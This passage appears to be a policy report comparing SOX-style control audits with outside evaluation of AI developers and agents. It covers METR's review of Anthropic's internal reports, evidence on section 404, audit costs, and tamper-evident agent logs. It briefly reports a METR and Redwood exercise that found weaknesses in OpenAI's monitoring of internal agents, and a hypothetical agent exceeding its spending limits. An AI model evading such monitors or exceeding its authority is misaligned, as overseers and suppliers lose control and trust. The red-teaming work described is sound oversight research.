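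The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

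Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The finding about the August report is more relevant to attestation. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had markedly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

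The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have found either problem, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to internal documents.

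Readers of METR's reports face a similar difficulty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

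Audit clients' records are confidential too, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish METR's work from an attestation. But readers of an audit report can look up the criteria, the standard of evidence and the meaning of the opinion. METR had to judge the August report partly against a threshold that Anthropic had written, and gave a range of plausible answers instead of a standard level of assurance. That was probably the honest way to report such uncertain evidence, but another evaluator would have difficulty repeating it.

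These reports also concern the pace of research, and they offer the bracket manufacturer no assurance about a Claude-based purchasing agent. Other METR work is closer to agent controls. In one three-week exercise, METR and the research group Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes when Bot Mutiny summarised the work.

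### Payment and access

Companies pay the firms that audit them, and US law has rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A listed company's audit committee hires the auditor, so the executives don't choose who examines them. The firm may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems. The lead partner must stop leading the client's audit after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on that audit within the previous year.

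METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them. It also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Control of access may matter more than money. If a listed company withholds important records, its auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. If the law requires an audit of the company's controls, the company has then failed to meet that requirement. An AI company that ends its evaluator's access may break a public promise and lose some goodwill.

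METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public being told. It also says that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

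The announced terms have since improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance. However, the reports of 5 November, from work that had begun in August, describe a broader right to redact any non-public information.

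Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners have the government's authority behind them and Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small, and that accountants' rules would disqualify many of its staff because of their social ties to AI companies. Some of the criticism of METR's funding is weaker, because Gyges suspects that one grant came indirectly from a funder whose main donors invest in Anthropic and was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof of the intention.

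METR's published findings are evidence that it can be a meaningful check. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey, and in November it also criticised the August report. METR kept its access after the May review. But readers can't tell what an evaluator would have published if its access had been guaranteed, and Gyges's point about revocable access would apply to any evaluator, however honest.

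### Whether the law requires an outside audit

US federal law has no general requirement for outside audits of AI developers' safety controls or of the agents that other companies use. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Several companies have made promises, including Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A listed AI developer is subject to SOX, but the auditor's opinion covers its financial reporting.

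California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

New York City requires a small group of deployers to have their tools audited. Employers there may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law works partly because it specifies an outcome the auditor can measure.

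The EU's AI Act goes further but still relies heavily on self-assessment. Most providers of the high-risk systems on its main list will be able to check their own compliance. Outside checks apply mainly to some biometric systems and to products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

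An agent that buys brackets is not on the EU's high-risk list and makes no hiring decisions. The manufacturer needs an outside opinion on the agent only if the agent matters to the audited accounts or if a customer, supplier, lender or insurer insists on one.

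## Whether audited controls improve financial reporting

Larger US listed companies have had to report on their controls since November 2004, so there are two decades of evidence on what such a system achieves. The evidence bears on four questions: whether the system reduces errors in the accounts, whether the auditor's opinion adds anything to management's assessment, whether investors get a warning before errors come to light, and whether strong controls deter fraud.

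Many of the studies measure errors by counting restatements. A company restates when it corrects accounts it has already published, typically because the errors could have misled investors. Restatements are useful to researchers because they are public and dated, but they include only the errors that someone found. If auditors look harder, restatements may rise even as the accounts improve. This seems to have happened after SOX. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports that restatements first rose sharply, mostly because of closer scrutiny, and then fell just as sharply.

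### Errors in the accounts

Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting appears to have improved after SOX, but that research on whether SOX was the cause is weak. Restatements came to involve smaller sums and were more often due to honest mistakes. Companies also used accruals less to inflate their profits. An accrual is an entry for income or a cost with no matching cash payment in the same period. If the bracket manufacturer assumes that 1 per cent of its customers will fail to pay, instead of 3 per cent, its profit rises although it has received no more cash. But companies increasingly adjusted real decisions, such as how much to produce, to reach a profit target, and this probably replaced some of the manipulation of accruals.

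The cause is hard to establish because so much changed at once. Stock exchanges tightened their listing rules, the SEC got a larger budget, and investors had just seen Enron and WorldCom collapse. SOX applied to every large listed company, so researchers had no comparable large companies that were exempt.

Small companies provide a better comparison, because those with a public float under $75 million could delay compliance with section 404. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, except that only the second had to comply in 2004. Iliev (2010) used this threshold in *The effect of SOX section 404* and found that compliance led companies to report more conservative earnings. According to Coates and Srinivasan, companies just above the threshold had significantly lower accruals than those just below it. Iliev also found that compliance, on balance, reduced the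 market value of small companies, and the shares of companies below the threshold rose when the SEC extended their delay.

This is good evidence that section 404 changed the accounts, but lower accruals do not necessarily mean fewer errors, since a company can be too cautious as well as too optimistic. The comparison covers small companies at the very start, when auditors were using the PCAOB's original, more laborious standard. Companies near a threshold may also try to stay below it. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) notes that some may pay larger dividends or buy back shares to avoid the auditor's attestation. If better-run companies are more or less likely than others to do this, the two groups are no longer alike.

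Two other comparisons in the review by Coates and Srinivasan had similar results. European companies with US listings had to comply with section 404 only after 2006. Analysts' profit forecasts for them then became more accurate and closer together, and improved more than forecasts for similar foreign companies without a US listing. American banks had to report on their controls under separate rules adopted in 1992, and afterwards the money they set aside for bad loans was a better guide to their actual losses. Together, these studies make it likely that requiring companies to report on their controls improves their accounts somewhat.

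### What the auditor's opinion adds

The small companies in Iliev's comparison faced management's assessment and the auditor's opinion together, so researchers can't separate their effects using these results. To separate them, researchers need companies whose managers assess the controls but whose auditors give no opinion on them.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. They estimate that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees, but some exempt companies failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective. Because these companies did not fix the problems, their operating performance was an estimated $719 million lower. The failure to disclose also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

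Adding the two costs together would be misleading. Poorer performance is a real loss, but a delayed fall in the share price mostly shifts a loss from shareholders who sell in the meantime to those who buy from them. The cost of poorer performance alone was nearly twice the savings in fees. It fell on the shareholders of only a fraction of the exempt companies, while all exempt companies saved on fees. The estimate of this cost is less certain than that of the fee savings, because nobody can directly observe which companies had unreported weaknesses, or how well they would have done if they had reported and fixed them.

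The SEC's 2020 exemption for low-revenue companies produced a different result. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, last revised November 2024) compared changes at companies below the $100 million revenue line with changes at companies just above it. The paper found no evidence that the exemption increased material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals at the exempted companies.

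The first of these measures is weak, because a company with no control audit has one fewer person looking for weaknesses. The other two are stronger. McCallen and colleagues also found that exempted companies rarely paid for a control audit voluntarily, which they take as a sign that the companies did not think it worth the money. Managers may also prefer not to have their work checked.

Both papers could be right. Many of the companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 had already been through years of control audits and may have kept their good habits after the requirement ended. Many of the companies in the earlier study had never had a control audit. If this explains the different findings, an auditor's opinion is most valuable while a company is still building its controls, but neither paper tests that directly.

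Restatement rates don't settle the matter. SEC figures in the GAO study of 2025 give the average share of companies that made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016:

| Type of company | Auditor's opinion on controls | Material restatements per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small companies | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized companies | Required | 2.7% |
| Large companies | Required | 1.5% |
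| Emerging growth companies | Exempt | 4.0% |

Small companies exempt from control audits restated their financial statements about as often as mid-sized companies with audited controls. Emerging growth companies restated more often, but they are generally younger, and young companies may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor examines their controls.

GAO also drew its own random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies in it, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59 per cent). It is tempting to conclude that companies have worse controls when no auditor examines them. GAO cautions that the sample cannot be generalised to all companies, and the gap is small for a sample of this size. A standard test divides the difference between the two shares by the variation that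 chance would produce:

z = (0.732 − 0.591) / √(0.67 × 0.33 × (1/56 + 1/44)) ≈ 1.5

Here 0.67 is the share for all 100 companies. Researchers usually look for a z of about 2. If the two groups were really the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time.

Even a larger sample would not reveal whether companies that cite a material weakness have worse controls than those that don't, or are more candid about them. And because all 100 companies had restated, the sample can't be used to estimate how often exempt companies need to restate.

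### Warnings before a restatement

In 93 of GAO's 100 cases, management cited ineffective controls, but by then the company was already announcing that its accounts were wrong. To be useful to investors, disclosure of a weakness has to come before the correction.

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines how often companies' control reports warned investors of weaknesses. The sample consisted of companies that had restated their accounts and could be shown to have had control weaknesses when they published the original, incorrect versions. Only 32.4 per cent had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports accompanying those original accounts. In the other cases, the company and its auditor had reported that the controls were effective.

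The proportion that gave a warning also fell over time, so some of the decline in adverse opinions on companies' controls may reflect unreported weaknesses rather than better controls. According to Coates and Srinivasan, the share of companies receiving an adverse opinion fell from 16.9 per cent in 2005 to 2.4 per cent in 2010.

Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu on a larger sample, which the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes. GAO and Cunningham each cite a further count. All four suggest that most restatements come without a warning:

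| Source | Group | Warned beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rice and Weber | Restating companies with known control weaknesses | 32.4% |
| American Accounting Association | 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010 | 134 companies (20%) |
| GAO, citing a study from 2023 | Companies that later restated | 34% had an adverse auditor's opinion during the misstatement or the year before |
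| Cunningham, citing the Center for Audit Quality | Control reports before material restatements, 2013 to 2022 | 8% to 26% cited the relevant problem |

The 20 per cent figure is low partly because 211 of the 659 companies never acknowledged a control weakness, even when they restated. Of the other 448, 134 (30 per cent) gave a warning, a share close to Rice and Weber's earlier result.

These samples include only companies that restated their accounts. They leave out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, which is the kind of success the law was meant to produce. The figures therefore measure how often companies that restated had reported a weakness beforehand. The share of all weaknesses that go unreported could be higher or lower than the share in these samples.

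The evidence is also mixed on how much investors can learn from the warnings that do appear. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) cites a 2010 study in which companies with a reported material weakness restated their financial statements more than twice as often as others, even excluding cases where the restatement itself may have prompted the report. But according to GAO, the Center for Audit Quality found in 2024 that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

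### Penalties for candour

Some companies probably fail to report weaknesses because their managers and auditors miss them. But Rice and Weber found patterns that suggest incentives matter too. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one after a recent change of management or auditor, perhaps because new managers can blame the weakness on their predecessors.

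In their 2015 study, Rice, Weber and Wu examined what happened to the 659 companies after they restated. One would expect the 525 that had given no warning to fare worse, since many of them had failed to do what the law required. In fact, the 134 that had given a warning generally suffered more. The American Accounting Association reports these differences:

| Consequence after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had given a warning |
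| --- | --- |
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or chief financial officer | 15% to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

The companies that gave warnings may simply have had worse problems. The researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction to its correction. The result also held among companies with signs of deliberate misreporting. These adjustments can't capture everything a regulator or plaintiff's lawyer knows about a company, but they make the simplest version of this explanation less likely.

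Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that disclosing a control weakness makes it hard for executives to claim later that they didn't know about it. Criminal liability for a false certification under section 906 depends on what the officer knew, so a written admission of weak controls could be used as evidence against that officer.

A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for silence would need to be. Suppose that reporting a weakness immediately costs a company an amount C, perhaps through a lower share price, and that the company has a probability q of having to restate later. Let S be the penalty after a restatement for a company that stayed silent, and D the penalty for one that disclosed. On financial grounds alone, reporting is worthwhile only if

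q × (S − D) > C

If C is $2 million and q is 10 per cent, reporting pays only if the penalty for silence (S) exceeds the penalty for disclosure (D) by more than $20 million. The 2015 results suggest that S was no larger than D, in which case reporting would never pay.

The formula omits the chance that reporting a weakness gets it fixed sooner, which would make a restatement less likely. It also omits managers who report because the law requires it or because they are honest. But a reporting system that depends on honest managers will get the least information from the companies where investors need it most. Rice, Weber and Wu recommend stricter enforcement against companies that fail to report weaknesses. They concede that this would be difficult, because judging whether controls are effective involves so much discretion that an honest mistake is hard to distinguish from a deliberately false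 report.

### Weak controls and later fraud

A 2017 journal article by Donelson and colleagues tested whether weak controls are associated with a higher risk of serious accounting fraud. Some have long argued that controls can do little about such fraud, because the senior managers who commit it can override them.

The study covered 14,093 annual auditors' opinions from the first years of section 404, of which 1,488 reported at least one material weakness. It counted frauds revealed in the three years after each opinion, using settled class actions and government enforcement cases. It excluded frauds revealed earlier because an auditor who already knows about a fraud will naturally report weak controls. This left 127 cases, more than 90 per cent of which named the chief executive or chief financial officer.

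The researchers paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with opinions on similar companies that reported none. Fraud later came to light in 2.49 per cent of the first group and 0.92 per cent of the second, or about 35 cases against 13. The risk was 2.7 times as high for companies with a weakness, but more than 97 per cent of them had no fraud revealed in the period. The GAO study reports that 36 of the 127 frauds followed an auditor's report of a material weakness, so more than 70 per cent did not. Investors should take a reported weakness seriously without treating a clean opinion as evidence that the managers are honest.

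Fraud was linked only to weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as poorly trained accounting staff or a feeble internal audit department, and not to weaknesses confined to a single process. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area the auditor had criticised. Donelson and colleagues conclude that weak company-wide controls give senior managers a general opportunity to commit fraud. They considered whether weak controls might instead be a symptom of dishonest management, but the weaknesses did not predict frauds that began later.

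The link between reported weaknesses and discovered fraud held when the researchers left out cases whose legal complaints mentioned the weakness report, and when they allowed for extra audit work in the following year. These tests address another possible explanation, that reporting a weakness attracts attention and so leads people to discover more frauds. Companies with weaknesses also had more unusual patterns in their accounts of the kind that tend to accompany manipulation, whether or not anyone had uncovered a fraud.

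All this is evidence of a higher risk, but it doesn't quite show that better controls deter fraud. To show that, researchers would need to know how many frauds never happened. Coates and Srinivasan do cite some evidence on detection, a study in which auditors uncovered 6 per cent of detected frauds before SOX and 24 per cent afterwards. Control audits could explain the increase, but SOX also made auditors more independent and subjected them to inspections.

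### The argument over compliance and accuracy

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, summed up his case against section 404 in 2025 as "Compliance ≠ Accuracy". A company's accounts can be right or wrong whether its controls are strong or weak, but he argues that the law treats the audit of controls as almost equal to the audit of the accounts. As a result, he says, companies design controls that are easy to audit, and documenting those controls takes up time auditors could have spent on the difficult accounting judgements that often lead to restatements.

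The first step of this argument is right, since even effective controls give only reasonable assurance. The claim that control work displaces better auditing is less well supported, because Cunningham relies mainly on reports from practitioners. Testing that claim properly would require a study of how auditors spend their hours and what they miss.

His use of restatement counts is also open to question. He takes the persistence of restatements as a sign that SOX has not materially reduced errors. Companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, which was 10 per cent more than the year before but 73 per cent below the peak of 1,788 in 2006. By his figures, the number of public companies has fallen by only about 38 per cent since SOX, so that fall can't account for the whole decline in restatements. SOX can't account for all of it either, because 2006 was an unusual year in which companies were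 still uncovering old errors.

Cunningham makes a stronger case when he criticises control reports as an early warning system, because few restatements follow such a warning. He accepts that section 404 may have reduced the manipulation of earnings, especially in its early years. The evidence therefore weakens the case for investors relying on published opinions about controls more than it weakens the case for the controls themselves.

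Defenders of the auditor's opinion reply that investors can't see inside a company and need someone independent who can. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes to exempt about 1,596 more companies from the requirement, but acknowledges that reduced disclosure could widen the gap between what insiders and investors know, and so weaken investor protection. The SEC expects the effect to be limited because all the companies affected by its proposal together make up only about 6 per cent of the market by public float.

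Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that the proposal would make lighter disclosure and no attestation the default for about 81 per cent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis. This is compatible with the SEC's 6 per cent, because the 81 per cent is a share of companies, not of their value, and includes many that are already exempt. Georgiev mainly objects that the proposal would let companies below the new size limit stay exempt indefinitely, whereas Congress exempted emerging growth companies only temporarily, while they became established.

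Much of this dispute is about whom investors should rely on. Cunningham would give more weight to executives' certifications and the board's oversight, partly because the wrongdoers are usually executives, not auditors. Personal responsibility may well deter some executives. But if they are usually the wrongdoers, investors also have reason to want someone else's opinion, especially since companies that admit to weaknesses seem to fare worse than those that keep quiet about them.

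### Measuring errors by agents

These studies rely on a public record of errors, which research on agents' controls would lack. Accounting standards define what counts as an error in published accounts, and a listed company has to correct material errors publicly. If the bracket agent cuts a price by mistake, the manufacturer can change it back the next morning without telling anyone outside the company. If most such errors never become public, researchers can't compare error rates at companies with and without audited agent controls.

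Counting the incidents that companies choose to disclose would not solve this. As with the restating companies that GAO studied, a manufacturer that reports ten errors may have a worse agent than one that reports two, or it may be more honest. Within one company, a count of reversed price changes and supplier complaints has the same flaw as a count of restatements, because it will rise if staff look harder for errors.

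The manufacturer could measure errors better if someone outside the purchasing team checked a new random sample of the agent's actions every month, always by the same rules. It could then use McCallen and colleagues' method. Suppose it introduces a new approval rule at half of its plants. The error rate there falls from 4 to 2 per cent, while the rate at the other plants falls from 4 to 3 per cent over the same months, perhaps because the model has improved. The best estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of one percentage point. This assumes that the two groups of plants would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more plausible if the company picks the plants at random.

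Of the findings about SOX, the one on candour is the most likely to apply to agents, because it concerns people's incentives more than accounting. A manager who reports that an agent keeps exceeding its limits creates a record that the company knew about the problem, and a supplier could later use that record in court. The companies' contract could counter this incentive to stay silent by requiring prompt reports of agent errors and setting a much higher penalty for concealing an error than for reporting it.

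The fraud findings are harder to apply to agents. They concern executives who deceive investors, while an agent may make a bad purchase because of a faulty price feed or a misread email. A weakness in one process could matter far more for such errors than it did for accounting fraud. Company-wide controls would still matter where the danger is a senior manager who can raise the agent's limits or switch off its log.

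## What audits and agent records cost

Auditors rarely bill separately for their opinion on a company's controls, so researchers have to estimate how much that opinion adds to the fee for the combined audit. The company also bears the cost of its own work on controls, which is hard to separate from the cost of ordinary bookkeeping. To find the cost of keeping and checking agent records, a company has to add up the costs of the individual parts.

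### The price of an auditor's opinion

GAO studied 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion between 2019 and 2023. In the year of the change, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent. The median increase was $80,000 in the year before, perhaps because some companies had asked their auditor to look at the controls early, and $47,000 in the year after.

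Among the 96 of these companies for which GAO had revenue figures, it found that non-exempt companies paid 19 per cent more in audit fees than exempt ones, after allowing for revenue. The two results come from nearly the same companies, so they are not independent evidence, and GAO warns that they may not hold for companies in general. A company often loses its exemption because it has grown, and growth can raise audit fees in ways that revenue doesn't capture, such as a new overseas subsidiary.

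Other estimates are similar. The SEC put the cost of the opinion at $210,000 per company per year in 2019, and cites a 2017 study that found audit fees rose by 8.8 per cent, or about $100,000. The opinion cost relatively more in the early years. GAO cites a study that found audit fees rose by more than 50 per cent when companies first became subject to the requirement between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 per cent at companies already subject to it.

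An extra $219,000 is about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million, but 0.002 per cent for one with sales of $10 billion. Large companies pay more than this because they have more to audit, but GAO cites two studies in which complying with section 404 still cost small companies a larger share of their assets. An exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. This forecast is well above GAO's median, and the company has an interest in staying exempt.

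People in the industry disagree about whether the cost is still rising. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and its fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Fees in GAO's sample did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023.

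### What companies spend on their own work

KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025) asked companies about their whole budget for complying with section 404, including outside help. The average for the 2024 financial year was $2.3 million and 15,581 hours. Larger companies spent more, but not in proportion to their revenue:

| Annual revenue | Average budget | Average hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than $5 billion | $1.5 million | 8,139 |
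| $5 billion to $25 billion | $2.7 million | 19,218 |
| More than $25 billion | $4.7 million | 35,594 |

The 146 participants were KPMG clients or represented other US companies. Almost three-quarters worked for listed companies in the SEC's largest size category, and 38 per cent worked in financial services, so the averages are a poor guide for a small manufacturer. KPMG also sells help with this work. Its budget figures may overlap with the audit fees that GAO measured, so the two should not be added together.

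The average budget was $1.6 million two years earlier, but some of the increase may come from a different mix of companies. In the earlier survey, 66 of the 83 companies that gave a budget had revenue below $10 billion. The later survey used different size groups, so we can't compare the mixes directly. Protiviti's *Calmer Audits, Higher Bar* (2025) is about as recent but rests on an informal poll. Protiviti's 2023 survey, which GAO cites, had more than 500 respondents and found average internal costs of about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more.

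KPMG's figures can also help estimate the cost of controls over agents. Dividing the average budget by the average hours gives about $148 an hour. The average company had 546 key controls, so each control cost about $4,200. KPMG reported $3,200 in its earlier survey. Much of this money pays for people's time. Testing whether a control worked took an average of 16 hours, and only 17 per cent of controls were fully automated.

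### Research at young companies

Compliance can also change what a company does with its money and staff. *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors* (Allen, 2025), given to a congressional subcommittee, describes a study of young companies, meaning those that were not yet profitable and needed outside capital to grow. Once these companies had to get an auditor's opinion on their controls, they spent less on research and produced fewer patents. Their patents also led to less follow-on work by others and covered a narrower range of technologies.

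Allen and her two co-authors suggest two reasons. Young companies are short of cash, so money for compliance has to come out of other spending. Formal controls also move decisions to more senior managers, which may discourage staff from trying risky ideas. The second reason would explain why the type of research changed even after the researchers adjusted for lower spending.

The study compared young companies subject to the requirement with mature companies also subject to it and with young companies exempt from it. Neither comparison is ideal. The exempt companies had a public float below $75 million, while the young companies subject to the requirement had an average market value of $564 million when it began. Many of the latter were probably much larger than the exempt ones, and the two groups might have diverged after the technology crash of 2000 even without the requirement. Mature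 companies do a different kind of research, so they might have responded differently to the same economic conditions.

Allen found no improvement in the young companies' financial reporting, although mature companies did benefit. The study could have missed an improvement, and it covers the period when the requirement was introduced and audits were more laborious. Companies' own statements are even weaker evidence. One biotechnology company told the SEC that an exemption would save it about $1 million in 2020, which it would spend on research, but that doesn't show how much research the requirement had prevented.

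### The SEC's plan to exempt four companies in five

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the auditor's opinion only from "large accelerated filers", its name for the biggest listed companies. It would also raise the minimum public float for entering this group from $700 million to $2 billion. At present, a middle group of companies with floats from $75 million to $700 million also needs the opinion, unless they qualify for an exemption. The SEC would abolish this group, so for many companies the threshold for needing the opinion would rise from $75 million to $2 billion.

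Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) explains that the requirement would apply only to companies that had met the size test for two consecutive years and had filed reports with the SEC for five years. A newly listed company would therefore be exempt for its first five years, whatever its size. Based on the SEC's figures, 88 companies would be exempt only because of this waiting period.

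The SEC estimates that the share of companies outside the requirement would rise from about 54 per cent to about 81 per cent, though these companies account for only 6.5 per cent of the total public float. The 1,596 newly exempt companies would save $210,000 each a year, or about $335 million in total. The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also lets companies disclose less, would save about $1.9 billion a year.

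The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list their shares. Allen cites an estimate that removing SOX altogether might change the annual number of new listings by only 0.01 per cent, because so many candidates would already be exempt. That estimate is based on the existing exemptions, which are less generous to large newly listed companies than the proposed ones.

The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026. Georgiev doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies, so opponents might challenge a final rule in court. White & Case's *The SEC's filer status proposal* points out that even if the SEC adopts the proposal, all listed companies would still have to maintain controls, assess them, certify their reports and have their accounts audited.

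The record of companies that are already exempt suggests that self-assessment reveals many problems without getting them fixed. In recent years, about 42 per cent of companies in the smallest size category reported ineffective controls, compared with 16 per cent in the middle group and 5 per cent in the largest. About a quarter of the smallest companies had reported ineffective controls for four years in a row. Small companies have fewer accountants, so the lack of an auditor's opinion can't explain the whole difference. Companies with audited controls may also repair a weakness before the year-end assessment, which keeps it out of these figures.

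### A similar duty for small users of agents

A law on AI agents could copy the structure of the SEC's proposal. Every company that uses agents would keep logs, set limits and check its own controls, but only those with the most at stake would pay for an outside auditor's opinion on those controls.

Deciding who has the most at stake is difficult. Public float is a reasonable measure for SOX, which protects investors, but a much worse measure of the harm an agent could do to a supplier or customer. A firm of ten people might run an agent that signs contracts for hundreds of clients, while a huge company might use agents only to summarise meetings. A better threshold would depend on the agent's authority, such as how much money it can commit in a day or how many outsiders' accounts it can change.

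Companies might try to stay under any such threshold, as some do with public float under SOX. A company could divide one agent's work among five agents with smaller limits, so the threshold should apply to all of its agents together.

A five-year grace period before audits would make little sense for agents. A new company may need time before it can afford an audit, but nobody has yet seen how a newly deployed agent fails. If audits are most useful while a company is building its controls, as the studies of SOX exemptions may suggest, an agent's first year of use would be a good time to audit it.

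If audits were voluntary, companies would probably commission few of them. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily obtained an auditor's opinion on their controls in 2024. It acknowledges that a company may ignore benefits that go to others, such as greater confidence in the market. Suppliers would likewise benefit from an audit of the manufacturer's agent without paying for it, though they could make an audit a condition of doing business.

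### Storing and protecting the log

Consider a large company whose agents take a million actions a day, each adding 20 kilobytes to the log. That comes to 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies have long charged for standard storage, keeping a year's log for another year would cost

7,300 × $0.025 × 12 ≈ $2,200

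If the company kept each year's log for seven years, it would eventually store about 51 terabytes at a cost of around $15,000 a year. The size of each entry matters more than the exact price. Twenty kilobytes holds about 3,000 words, but an agent that sends a long contract to the model at every step might generate 400 kilobytes per step. One year's log would then be 146 terabytes and cost about $44,000 a year to keep. Software can avoid much of this storage by saving each document once and having later entries refer to it by its hash.

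Protecting the log against tampering takes little computing power. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder, took a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The extra 240 bytes would add only about 1 per cent to a 20-kilobyte entry.

The median leaves out most of the processing time, because after every 100 events the prototype spent about 30 milliseconds sealing the batch and signing a checkpoint. For a million actions a day, recording would take 48 seconds and sealing about 300 seconds, a total of just under six minutes of computing. The main tests used synthetic events on a single computer. In a smaller test on 38 events from real coding tasks, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median time for a plain log.

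Publishing the checkpoints can cost more than storing the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one checkpoint per 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain. That would be about $8,400 a year for the large company. On Ethereum's main network, the estimate is $6,885 per 100,000 events, or about $25 million a year. Both figures depend on assumed fees, which fluctuate.

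The company can control this cost by publishing checkpoints at fixed intervals instead of after a fixed number of actions. On the cheaper network, one checkpoint a minute would cost about $1,200 a year, however many actions the agents took.

These figures don't include the time of the engineers who connect the recorder to each tool and keep it working when the tools change. That time could easily cost more than the storage and computing combined.

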